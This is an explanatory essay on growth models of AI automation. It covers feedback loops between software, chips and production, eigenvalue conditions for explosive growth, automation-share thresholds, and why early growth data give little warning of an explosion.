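With σ = 1, this is the one-sector condition. If α, γ and β are all one half, the left side is 2σ, so growth explodes when σ exceeds one half, even though people still do half the tasks in production and half in research. The example assumes that more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues find that if tasks complement each other more strictly, growth explodes only if machines do all of them.

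The condition was right, but the original proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026) published a shorter proof, produced by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. Jones calls the left side of the inequality a "loop gain", an engineering term for how much a signal grows on one trip round a circuit. The first factor measures how strongly ideas raise capital, and the second how strongly capital raises ideas. Depreciation, the steady loss of capital through wear, doesn't change the condition, because a constant percentage loss eventually becomes trivial next to growth rates that keep rising.

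Aghion and colleagues' fourth example has two technologies, one for cognitive tasks and one for physical tasks. The cognitive technology improves itself until its growth becomes explosive, and then speeds up the physical one. Better physical technology doesn't help cognitive research, so the two don't reinforce each other as software and chips do.

They also doubted that AI would escape diminishing returns, because the easy ideas may be running out for any researcher, human or AI. AI might help the fishermen, they wrote, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". AI may still avoid another cause of diminishing returns, the growing time human researchers need to learn what is already known, because it can absorb far more of that knowledge.

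### The general condition

The one-sector model combines chips, whose β is about 0.2, with everything else the economy produces, which obscures the fields where progress responds strongly to research. Davidson and colleagues' model treats fields separately and can link any number of them in a network. Growth explodes if the network's feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

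To make this precise, list every effect in a table, which mathematicians call a matrix. Each entry gives the effect of one field on research in another, divided by diminishing returns in the field that receives the help. For the explosive software and chip example, the entries are p/m = 0.8/0.5 and q/n = 0.6/0.8:

| | Help from software | Help from chips |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0 | 1.6 |
| To chips | 0.75 | 0 |

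The table converts the current growth rates of all the fields into the rate each field could sustain with support from fields growing that fast. If software and chips both grow at 10%, the sustainable rates are 16% for software and 7.5% for chips. The ratio between the two rates has changed, so it is hard to tell whether the system as a whole is speeding up.

For certain proportions, however, the table multiplies every growth rate by the same number. If software grows at 10% and chips at 6.85%, the sustainable rates are 10.95% and 7.5%, both about 1.095 times as high. Such a number is an eigenvalue of the matrix. A matrix may have several, and the largest one, written Λ here, measures the strength of all the loops combined. Davidson and colleagues' theorem distinguishes three cases:

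- Λ < 1: growth settles on a balanced growth path.
- Λ = 1: the system is exactly on the boundary.
- Λ > 1: growth explodes.

For two fields that help only each other, Λ is the square root of the loop gain, because the loop has two links. The example's loop gain of 1.2 gives a Λ of 1.095, and lowering q to 0.4 reduces Λ to about 0.89. Capital is one more row in the table, with 1−α as its diminishing returns. For today's economy in the one-sector model, Λ is only about 0.23.

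Comparing the fields' actual growth rates with the special proportions shows why the theorem holds. Suppose Λ is above 1 and one field's growth rate lags furthest behind its place in those proportions. All the other fields are growing at least in proportion to it, so they can support growth in that field at least Λ times as fast as its current rate. Its growth rate must therefore rise, and the higher the rate already is, the faster it rises. This pattern produces explosive growth, and because even the field furthest behind follows it, every field reaches infinity in finite time.

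If Λ is below 1, the same reasoning applies to the field that is furthest ahead. The other fields can't support its current growth, so it slows down. As with human research alone, growth then falls toward zero if the number of human researchers is constant, and settles at a positive rate if that number keeps rising.

On the boundary, the loops alone produce steady exponential growth if the human workforce is constant. If the workforce instead grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so growth is superexponential but has no singularity.

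The argument assumes that each field helps every other, at least indirectly. Otherwise one part of the network could grow explosively while the rest did not. It also assumes that the entries in the table are constant, although they would change as AI took over more tasks or as a field approached physical limits.

When AI does all the research, the eigenvalue again reduces to a sum. If r is 0.5 for software and 0.4 for chips, Λ is 0.9 and growth fades. If AI's earnings also pay for more chips, and a 1% increase in total AI research capacity raises output, and with it the number of chips bought, by 0.15%, then Λ becomes 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.05. Growth is then explosive, even though each loop alone is well below the threshold of 1. The margin is small, because Λ would fall to 0.95 if r for software were 0.4 instead of 0.5.

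Earlier work contains parts of this result. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) mentions an earlier growth model in which factors of production can create a singularity together even if none could do so alone. The 2020 paper's own singularity scenario relies only on the internal dynamics of intelligence, so it has no economic loop. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) extends Aghion and colleagues' work with many tasks of varying difficulty and derives how far automation must go in production and research. It includes the economic loop but has only one general level of technology, so it can't separate the effects of automating chip research and software research.

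The third example in Aghion and colleagues' 2017 model already joins capital and ideas in a loop, so Davidson and colleagues' column is too narrow in describing the model as a single equation for a machine's capability. Aghion and colleagues' main omission was the network of separate technologies with different diminishing returns. The omission matters because automation is likely to reach some fields of research much earlier than others.

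### Three loops that turn at different speeds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI development into three loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, AI does the research behind better chips, including work at chip designers, manufacturers and the firms that build the manufacturing machines. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips, including building the factories and mining the raw materials. The last column gives Forethought's very uncertain estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

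| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new frontier model, less for fine-tuning | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, many more to produce a new stock of chips | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in this order too. AI companies can observe and record their own software work, while much of the knowledge in chip manufacturing passes from one specialist to the next. Automatic feedback is also harder to get from hardware experiments because they take place in the physical world. Chip production requires capable robots, and AI has advanced relatively slowly in robotics.

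The chip-production loop is the slowest, but Forethought considers it the most likely to accelerate by itself, with a probability of about 80%. Forethought reasons that if robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build more. Any improvement in the robots' technology then pushes r above 1, unless the difficulty of obtaining raw materials grows faster than technology improves. For all three loops together, Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90%.

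The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates in the model, but it doesn't include any of these delays, so two systems with the same Λ can take very different times to accelerate. Ord argues that delays can even prevent a singularity unless the generation time (the time an improvement takes to go once around the loop) shrinks toward zero.

Software could improve several times before the next generation of chips arrives. If the software loop is strong enough alone, it could drive most of the early progress using existing chips, even if AI automates chip research at the same time. If it isn't, software may improve quickly for a while and then slow down until more or better chips arrive. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that software would improve about a thousandfold before slowing, with the hardware loops driving later progress. 80,000 Hours similarly gives a few months for a software-led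 acceleration and 5 to 20 years for one led by chips and robots.

Faster chip design could narrow this gap. Azalia Mirhoseini, a co-creator of AlphaChip, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that developers can do little to design chips and models together today because new AI methods arrive much faster than new chips. Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie founded Ricursive Intelligence to address this, and the company raised $300 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Architect Labs says it can already turn most changes in Redwood's specification into new, verified hardware within 48 hours. This is possible only because Redwood runs on a reconfigurable chip. Chips for data centres must still be manufactured, which would take months even if design were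 instant.

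## How the automated share of work sets the threshold

AI now does part of the work in many fields and all of it in very few, so a condition that assumes fully automated research doesn't describe the present. Davidson and colleagues model partial automation with the automation share f, the fraction of a sector's tasks, weighted by their importance to output, that AI does instead of people. In their model, growth explodes once f exceeds 13% in every sector. This figure follows from a short derivation, but it depends heavily on the estimated returns to chip research and on the definition of f, which is easy to misread.

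### Work as a bundle of tasks

Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks to design, and AI does two of them. The task model combines the work of AI and people into one quantity:

effective labour = (AI labour)^f × (human labour)^(1−f)

In this example f is 0.2. If some tasks matter more than others, f is the total weight of the tasks AI does, so the same two tasks could make f as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.6. AI labour, the amount of work AI systems can do, rises with the number of chips, the computing power of each chip and the efficiency of the software.

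The exponents come from how the tasks combine. The model raises the quantity of each task to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. If AI does two tasks with a weight of 0.1 each, together they contribute AI labour to the power 0.2. The economist Joseph Zeira proposed this kind of model in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues use it to interpret the exponents in their equations as shares of automated tasks.

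When the automated share of work, f, is 0.2, doubling AI labour raises effective labour by 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. But AI labour grows with output and with better chips and software, while the number of people doesn't. A thousandfold increase in AI labour would quadruple effective labour with no extra people. A higher f therefore makes effective labour depend more on AI labour, which is part of the feedback loop, and less on the number of people, which isn't.

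Automating a task may bring no gain at first. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't make production cheaper. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. For US private business since 1950, they estimate that machine productivity on automated tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity on the tasks people still do.

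The formula assumes unit substitutability between tasks. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use 1% more of it relative to human work, so the share of spending that goes to AI stays the same. Enough AI work can then make up for any shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their column that this rules out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do, though they consider such bottlenecks important. All the thresholds that follow depend on this assumption.

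### Following one percent of AI labour round the loop

The model has four sectors: the production of goods and services, research on AI software, research on chips, and research on all other technology (general research). Their automation shares are fY, fS, fH and fA. The three kinds of research have returns rS, rH and rA, and α is again the share of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, in production.

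Suppose AI labour rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same. In goods production, effective labour rises by fY %. Output rises by less at first because capital hasn't changed, but investment then raises capital and output until both are fY % higher. The economy can then buy fY % more chips.

Software research effort rises by fS %, which eventually makes software fS × rS % more efficient, so the same chips can do that much more work. Similarly, chip research eventually gives each chip fH × rH % more computing power.

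General research improves technology in the rest of the economy by fA × rA %. This helps AI indirectly, by raising output, which pays for more chips. As in the one-sector model, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1/(1−α) % once capital has adjusted, so purchases of chips rise by fA × rA/(1−α) %. If this were the only channel, whether growth became explosive would depend on the loop gain in Jones's note, with the weight of AI in research replacing the weight of capital.

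All four gains increase AI labour, so the original 1% comes back as their sum. Growth explodes if

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1−α) > 1

The terms add because every sector uses the same AI labour. In the earlier software and chip example, the strengths multiplied because a gain had to pass through both fields before it returned. The new condition is a special case of the general network condition, and the sum exceeds 1 exactly when the eigenvalue Λ does.

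Human labour doesn't appear in the sum, because it affects how fast the economy grows below the threshold but not whether growth explodes.

### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues set r to 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and the labour share, 1−α, to 0.6. The condition becomes

fY + 1 × fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA > 1

If AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector, 1% more AI labour leads to 0.1% more output, 0.1% better software and 0.5% better chips. General research adds another 0.05% to output. These gains sum to about 0.75%, less than the initial 1%, so the loop fades. At 15% automation, they sum to 1.13%, and growth becomes explosive.

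The table gives the thresholds for different patterns of automation. The last column repeats the calculation with r for chips lowered from 5 to 2.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Strength of the loop at full automation | Threshold | Threshold if r for chips is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% | 22% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% | 50% |
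| Everywhere except chip research | 2.53 | 40% | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Goods production only | 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | none | none |

Fully automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold, because this is the simple software loop with r equal to 1. Fully automating goods production alone also only just reaches it, because machines that do all the work can multiply at a steady rate, but their growth doesn't accelerate without better technology. Automating general research alone can't reach the threshold, because ideas in the economy as a whole get harder to find too quickly.

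Automating a task in chip research adds five times as much to the sum as automating an equally important task in goods production. In their column, Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at about ten, which doesn't match their coefficients. A ratio of about ten would be right for chip research compared with general research (5/0.53 ≈ 9.4).

In the six-year simulation, fully automated software research contributes 1 to the sum, and 5% automation in the other three sectors adds 0.05 × 6.53, or about 0.33. The total is 1.33, well above the threshold of 1. Once software is fully automated and its r is 1, any lasting automation in another sector is enough for an explosion, although the explosion could take a very long time if the sum is barely above 1.

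### What the thresholds are sensitive to

When all sectors are automated equally, chip research accounts for two thirds of the sum. The uniform threshold is 1/(2.53 + rH), where rH is the returns to chip research. This gives 13% for an rH of 5, 18% for 3, 22% for 2 and 28% for 1. If chip research had no returns, the threshold would be 40%.

The right value may be below 5. That estimate describes how transistor density responded to past research, and progress may get harder as transistors approach physical limits. The loop also depends on how much computing power a company gets for its money, which isn't the same as density. At a value of 3, Forethought's figure for the contribution of human thinking, the threshold for automating chip research alone would be 33%, compared with 20% in the original calibration.

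The estimate of r for software has little effect on the uniform threshold, which rises from 13% to 14% if r is 0.5 and falls to 12% if it is 2. But it has a large effect on the six-year scenario, where lowering r for software to 0.5 reduces the sum from 1.33 to 0.83, and growth no longer explodes. Growth in that scenario explodes only if r for software is above about 0.67. The effective r could be lower than that if computing power for experiments limits software research as much as the more pessimistic estimates suggest, and explosive growth would then require more automation outside software.

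General research has little effect on the threshold. Leaving it out raises the uniform threshold only to 14%, so the dispute over how to measure the whole economy's productivity, which is serious for other growth models, matters little here.

Including a fixed input such as land also has little effect on the threshold. Suppose land receives 10% of income, capital 30% and labour 60%. A 1% rise in effective labour then raises output by only 0.86%, even after capital has adjusted, because the amount of land stays the same. The coefficient on general research falls from 0.53 to 0.46, but the software and chip terms are unchanged, and the uniform threshold rises only from 13.3% to 13.7%.

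The effect is larger if research also needs something that can't expand. If a fixed input has a weight of 10% in all three kinds of research as well, the uniform threshold rises to 15%. Software research alone could then contribute at most 0.9, so it would fall short of the boundary even if AI did all the work. Both calculations assume that more of the other inputs can make up for the fixed one. If they can't, the fixed input can be a severe bottleneck even when its weight is small.

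### What f does and doesn't measure

The automation share f counts each task by its weight in research, so an f of 13% does not mean that 13% of workers use AI or that AI writes 13% of the code. For example, if coding has a weight of 30% in software research, AI does 80% of the coding, and people do everything else, fS is 24%. The figures that AI companies publish about automated work therefore need converting before they can be compared with a threshold.

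With unit substitutability, the weight of a set of tasks equals its share of spending, so f can be checked against data. An f of 13% in goods production means that 13% of spending on labour and the AI that has replaced it goes to AI. This spending makes up 60% of all income from production, so AI would receive about 8% of the total. According to Jones and Tonetti, about 3.0% now goes to all computers and other information technology in US private business. By this measure, 13% is a demanding level of automation, because AI's share of income would have to be well over twice the share that now goes to all information technology.

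Counting tasks can give a very different answer. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the tasks needed in each of several industries and estimate which ones machines did in each decade, counting each task equally. In computer and electronics manufacturing, machines did more than 85% of the tasks in recent years, but capital received only 46% of the industry's income in 2017 and an average of 41% over the preceding three decades. If all tasks had equal weights and unit substitutability held, capital would have received about 85%.

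Part of the gap may come from the crude measurement, and part from automated tasks being less important than the rest. But the weights also seem to change over time. The share of income going to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the economy uses vastly more computing power. With constant weights, that share would have stayed the same if computers had done a fixed set of tasks, and should have risen if they had taken over new ones. Jones and Tonetti explain the fall by weaker substitutability between tasks, which means that as computing gets cheaper, the tasks it does make up a shrinking share of total cost.

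The explosion condition therefore relies on an unsafe assumption, that the weight is constant. The condition describes what would eventually happen if f stayed at its present value forever. If f exceeds the threshold for a few years and then falls below it, growth speeds up for a while but doesn't explode. An economy can also be on its way to an explosion while f is still below 13%, if f keeps rising.

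Aghion and colleagues identify a related problem with the original task model. In that model, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks done by machines, and long-run growth in income per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus that share. If the model were right, automation since the Industrial Revolution would have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

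Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, and their average rate of automation since then implies a share of roughly four fifths by 2023. In the original task model, with technology growing at a constant rate, growth would have more than tripled over that period and capital's share would have risen from about 33% to 80%. Growth did not triple, and capital's share was 42% in 2023.

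Davidson and colleagues avoid this contradiction by treating earlier machines as ordinary capital, with a constant share of 40%, and counting only AI in f. The automation share therefore starts from zero. This lets the model begin with the steady growth of the past, but it also assumes that each task AI takes over, unlike those taken over by earlier machines, permanently raises the share of income going to an input that can multiply.

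### Chip-design software as a test

The assumption that f starts from zero seems least plausible in chip research, which contributes most to the threshold. Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* traces commercial logic synthesis programs to the 1980s. These programs turn a description of what a circuit should do into a network of logic gates. Along with better programs for placing and connecting components, simulating circuits and checking designs, they let designers' productivity keep pace with increasingly complex chips.

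ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, gives an idea of how much work these tools saved. It estimates that a low-power chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million, or 23 times as much, without the innovations in design technology since 1993. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* reports a later estimate by Andrew Kahng of the University of California San Diego, who had long been involved with the roadmap. He estimated that a portable consumer chip cost about $40 million to design in 2011, but would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in design software between 1993 and 2009.

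On a naive reading of f, tools were doing more than 95% of chip-design work by 2001, nearly five times the threshold for chip research. The feedback loop was also already closed, because better chips made design software more powerful. But transistor density kept doubling about every two years, without accelerating. If the naive reading were right, this record would refute the model.

However, tools can save a lot of human work without having a large weight. Suppose tools have a weight f of 0.5 in chip design. If they become 23 times as powerful, a company can produce the same design with one twenty-third of the people, which saves 96% of the human work. Design is also just one part of chip research, and transistor density depends mainly on manufacturing. ITRS noted that investment in process technology had "by far dominated" investment in design technology. If design has a weight of 0.2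 in chip research, tools with a weight of 0.5 in design have a weight of only 0.1 in chip research overall.

Even an earlier share of 10% means that tools contributed to past research, so Davidson and colleagues could reply that the estimated r of 5 already includes their help. Suppose chips improved by 35% a year while research effort, measured by the effective number of researchers, grew by 7%. These rates are close to the historical ones and give an r of 5. Suppose also that design software had a weight of 20% in chip research all along, and that its capacity grew by about 42% a year, 35% from better chips and 7% from larger purchases. Total effort then grew by 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 42 = 14% a year, and the true r was 35/14, or 2.5.

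With an r of 2.5, growth explodes when machines have a weight of 40% in chip research. Design software already has 20%, so AI must take over another 20 percentage points from people. The model gives the same 20-point threshold when it starts from zero with an r of 5. Ignoring the old tools makes r look too high, which lowers the threshold by 20 points, but it also makes the existing machine share look 20 points too low, so the two errors cancel. They also cancel for other starting weights. If the tools' weight was 50%, the true r was about 1.4 and the threshold is 70%, which is again 20 points away. Automating chip research alone would fail to produce an explosion only if the tools' weight was already above 80%, because people would then be doing too little of the work for AI to take over another 20 points.

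This reply makes starting from zero much more reasonable, but it assumes that the tools' weight stayed constant. Design software spread from layout to circuits and then to logic, so its weight probably rose. If it did, some of the past growth in effective research effort came from newly automated tasks, and the true r is lower still. If these tasks added 3.5 percentage points a year to the growth of effort in the example, r was 2, and AI would have to take over another 30 percentage points of chip research instead of 20.

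The example also affects what should count as new automation. An AI system that replaces an engineer at a task raises f by the full weight of that task, but one that replaces an older design program mostly swaps one machine for another, so the human share stays the same. A rising share of chip-design work done by AI could therefore overstate progress toward the threshold.

As software took over the drawing of layouts, chip designers spent more of their time on larger and more complex designs, many of which would have been impractical before. Aghion and colleagues discuss a general version of this idea, due to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which research creates new tasks for people as quickly as it automates old ones. The automated fraction, the growth rate and capital's share of income can then all stay constant despite continual automation. If the same happened with AI, reaching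 13% once wouldn't guarantee staying above the threshold. If AI did 15% of the work in every sector and new human tasks then grew to a quarter of all work, f would fall to about 11%, back below the threshold, unless AI learned to do some of the new tasks.

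## Why growth responds slowly at first and then sharply

If AI does 8% of the work in every sector, the economy stays below the 13% threshold for explosive growth, but Davidson and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops still eventually double the growth rate of output. Another five percentage points of automation make growth explosive. The researchers call these effects "highly convex", which means that each extra point of automation adds more to long-run growth than the point before.

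### The feedback multiplier

Take software research again, with AI doing a share f of the work and people doing the rest. Suppose r is 1, f is 0.5, and the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both grow by 2% a year. Without help from better software, this growth would support software growth of 2% a year. But software that improves by 2% a year makes AI labour grow 2 points faster, and because AI has half the weight, research effort grows 1 point faster. This adds 1 point to software growth, which adds another 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 4% a year.

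Each round is r × f times as large as the last, so r × f is the strength of the loop. The rounds form a geometric series, so their sum is the first round divided by 1 − r × f. A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the growth that the outside inputs would support on their own, and a loop of strength 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

The same result follows from the idea production function. Let g be the growth rate of software, gC that of computing power and n that of human researchers. AI labour grows at gC + g, and on a balanced growth path software grows r times as fast as research effort:

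g = r × [f × (gC + g) + (1−f) × n]

Solving for g gives

g = r × [f × gC + (1−f) × n] ÷ (1 − r × f)

The numerator is the first round, and dividing by 1 − r × f adds all the later rounds. The table shows long-run software growth as a multiple of n when computing power grows as fast as the research workforce.

| Automation share | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5n | n | 1.25n |
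| 20% | 0.56n | 1.25n | 1.67n |
| 50% | 0.67n | 2n | 3.33n |
| 80% | 0.83n | 5n | no constant rate |
| 90% | 0.91n | 10n | no constant rate |
| 100% | n | no constant rate | no constant rate |

With r = 1, automating the first half of the work adds n to the growth rate, while going from 80% to 90% adds 5n. With r = 0.5, the loop's strength never exceeds 0.5, so even full automation only doubles the growth rate. Growth rises sharply only if r is high enough to bring the loop's strength close to 1.

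Errors in r also matter much more near the threshold. If AI does 20% of the work, changing r from 0.9 to 1.1 raises long-run growth from 1.1n to 1.4n. At 90% automation, the same change raises it from 4.7n to 110n. Estimates of r for AI software are uncertain by several tenths, so they can't support a precise forecast of long-run growth at high levels of automation.

The multiplier predates the recent work on AI research. In the original task model that Aghion and colleagues discuss, it is 1/(1−α), where α is the share of work done by machines. Raising α from one third to one half therefore increases long-run growth by a third.

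### When more automation slows growth

The table assumes that computing power keeps growing. If computing power is fixed and r = 1, the formula becomes (1−f) × n ÷ (1−f), which equals n for any f below 1. At 90% automation, the loop still multiplies outside growth by ten, but that growth now comes only from people, who do a tenth of the work. If their number grows by 2% a year, they contribute 0.2 percentage points, which the loop multiplies to 2%.

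If r is below 1, automation on fixed hardware lowers long-run growth. With r = 0.5, software growth falls from 0.5n without automation to 0.33n at 50% automation, 0.17n at 80% and 0.09n at 90%. If AI does all the research, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls toward zero, as in the simple software loop. If r is above 1, automation raises long-run growth even on fixed hardware, until the automated share f reaches 1/r and growth explodes.

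What decides the direction is whether AI labour grows faster than human labour. Automation shifts weight from one to the other, and the shift helps long-run growth only if the input gaining weight is the faster-growing one. Without automation, software grows at r × n, so the labour that AI could supply grows at gC + r × n. Automation therefore raises long-run growth if

gC > (1−r) × n

With r = 0.5, computing power must grow at least half as fast as the number of researchers. Frontier AI companies easily meet this condition now, because their computing power is growing at least as fast as their staff. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could later limit computing power. The fixed-hardware case would then become more relevant.

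Automation can make software better for centuries even if it lowers long-run growth. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so r = 0.5. Computing power is fixed and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, so software improves by 1% a year. AI then learns to do half the research tasks, and there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. Research effort rises tenfold at once, and software growth jumps from 1% to 10% a year. It falls to 5% after about seven years, drops below 1% after about a century, and finally approaches 0.67%, a third below the original rate. The software would still be better than it would have been without automation for several centuries.

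Aghion and colleagues mention that AI could also slow growth by weakening incentives. If some steps of innovation still need people, AI could make it easier for firms to take business from innovators. Firms would then have less reason to pay for human research, and growth might slow or even stop. The formula for g can't capture this because it takes the growth of human research as given.

### Adding up the rounds across many sectors

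When several sectors help one another, a gain in one can spread through the network by many routes, all of which add to long-run growth. Economists total their effects with the Leontief inverse, named after Wassily Leontief, who studied how industries use one another's products. Making more cars takes more steel, which takes more coal and lorries, and making those lorries takes still more steel. The Leontief inverse gives the total amount of each product needed after all these rounds. Applied to research, it gives the total growth in each field from a given amount of outside support.

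In the weaker of the two earlier software and chip examples, chip growth of 1% a year supports software growth of 1.6%, and software growth of 1% supports chip growth of 0.5%. Suppose a growing number of human chip researchers would by themselves support chip growth of 1% a year. This leads to 1.6% growth in software, which adds 0.8 points to chip growth, which adds 1.28 points to software growth, and so on. In the long run, chips improve by 5% a year and software by 8%, although the human researchers alone would support only 1% growth in chips.

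The multiplier for chips is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, because each trip round the loop returns 80% of the gain. If software growth of 1% supported chip growth of 0.56% instead of 0.5%, each trip would return 90%, and both long-run growth rates would double. At 0.625%, each trip would return the whole gain, and neither sector could grow at a constant rate. A small improvement in one link can greatly raise growth in every sector in the loop.

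The four-sector model works the same way. The next table uses the same returns to research and labour share as the 13% threshold, with the numbers of workers and researchers assumed to grow by 1% a year. If all four sectors have the same automation share, f, long-run output growth is 1.53% × (1−f) ÷ (1 − 7.53f).

| Automation share in every sector | Strength of all loops combined | Long-run output growth per year |
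|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 2.3% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 5.6% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 13% | 0.98 | 65% |
| 14% | 1.05 | no constant rate |

With these rounded parameters, growth doubles at about 7% automation, slightly below the 8% Davidson and colleagues report. The first eight percentage points of automation raise long-run growth by about 2 percentage points, and the next five raise it by more than 60.

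The distance between doubling and explosion depends on where AI takes over the work. The following calculations use the same parameters.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share that doubles long-run output growth | Share that makes growth explosive |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7% | 13% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 11% | 40% |
| Software research and goods production | 16% | 50% |
| Goods production only | 19% | about 100% |

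If AI takes over tasks only in goods production, most of the doubling has little to do with feedback. In this calibration, people improve chips and software so quickly that AI labour would grow by 7.5% a year without any automation, while human labour grows by 1%. Giving AI 19% of the work in production lets the economy benefit from the faster-growing input, even though the strength of the loop is still only 0.19.

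By contrast, when AI takes over tasks in all four sectors, the doubling comes from the feedback loops, whose combined strength is above 0.5. An economy whose growth has doubled could therefore be more than halfway to the threshold or only a fifth of the way there. To tell the difference, we would need to know which sectors AI had automated, and especially how much of the chip research it was doing.

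### Why no constant rate exists above the threshold

In the usual models without automation, long-run growth depends on population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same in a model with capital and a research sector, where the saving rate and research intensity mainly affect the level of output.

Below the threshold, automation raises the long-run growth rate by making the economy respond more strongly to growth in the outside inputs, but growth still depends on those inputs. In the software model with r = 1 and 90% automation, software grows at ten times n, so its growth would eventually fall to zero if researchers and computing power stopped growing. Fast growth therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain it without growth in those inputs.

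Above the threshold, each round is larger than the last. With r = 1.25 and f = 0.9, the strength of the loop is 1.125, so a first round of 2% leads to rounds of 2.25%, 2.53% and 2.85%, and the series has no finite sum. The formula for g gives −10n here, which doesn't describe any path the economy could follow. Software can't settle at a constant growth rate, because any rate it reached would support a higher one. Its growth keeps accelerating even if the outside inputs stop growing.

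The difference between constant and explosive growth can be smaller in practice than the terms suggest. Growth of 65% a year, the long-run rate at 13% automation, would multiply output about 150-fold in a decade. Physical limits would probably end such growth quickly, as they would end explosive growth. Having crossed the threshold matters most when outside support weakens, for example because companies can't obtain more chips.

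### Why growth data give little warning

These long-run rates describe the path an economy approaches if the automation share stays constant. Reaching that path can take a long time, because software must improve before it can add to research effort, and that extra effort must then produce further improvements.

Suppose software has an r of 1.25 (λ = 1 and β = 0.8), and researchers and computing power both grow by 2% a year. Without automation, software grows by 2.5% a year. In year 0, AI takes over a share of the research at the same cost as people, so research effort doesn't immediately jump. The table shows software's growth rate afterwards. The threshold is at 80% automation.

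| Automation share | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5% |
| 72% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 11% | 25% |
| 88% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 51% | infinite in year 120 |

After ten years, the growth rates at 72% and 88% automation differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, although one path will level off and the other will explode. Ordinary booms and recessions change an economy's growth rate by much more than that. The timing depends on how fast the outside inputs are assumed to grow. If researchers and computing power grew by 20% a year, all the growth rates in the table would be ten times higher and each change would happen ten times sooner.

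The idea production function explains why the two paths look so similar. Research effort grows by 2% + f × g, and diminishing returns subtract 0.8 × g, so each year the growth rate g changes by this percentage of itself:

2% + (f − 0.8) × g

Only the second term shows which side of the threshold the loop is on, because it is negative below 80% automation and positive above. But it is multiplied by the growth rate, so it is tiny while growth is slow. In year 0, the formula says the growth rate itself is rising by 1.8% a year on the lower path and 2.2% on the higher one. Both raise software growth from 2.5% to about 2.55% in the first year. The second term becomes important only when growth is already fast, so it comes too late to serve as a warning.

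Jones and Tonetti found a similar problem with a different model, in which tasks complement one another and the share of tasks that are automated rises over time. They simulate three futures in the January 2026 version of their paper. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth speeds up in all three for the next 75 years, and the paths are "indistinguishable" throughout.

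Growth also accelerates slowly in the revised version from March 2026. Jones and Tonetti calculate that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. They describe a flywheel effect, in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. But whether growth explodes depends on the last few tasks that only people can do, and we can learn almost nothing about those tasks from today's growth.

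A change in the long-run growth rate can also be hard to see in the data because the economy is not currently growing at its long-run rate. In the four-sector calculation, output would grow by 1.5% a year in the long run without AI. US output has grown by about 3% a year, partly because of one-time gains such as rising education. If those gains ran out while AI doubled the long-run rate to 3%, measured growth would hardly change, and an observer could conclude that AI had no effect, even though growth would have halved without it.

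Faster growth can be a false alarm too. In the fixed-hardware example, software growth jumps from 1% to 10% even though its long-run rate has fallen. Growth may also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* finds that the innovation process itself can cause instability and cycles, so a few years of rapid growth could be the rising part of a cycle.

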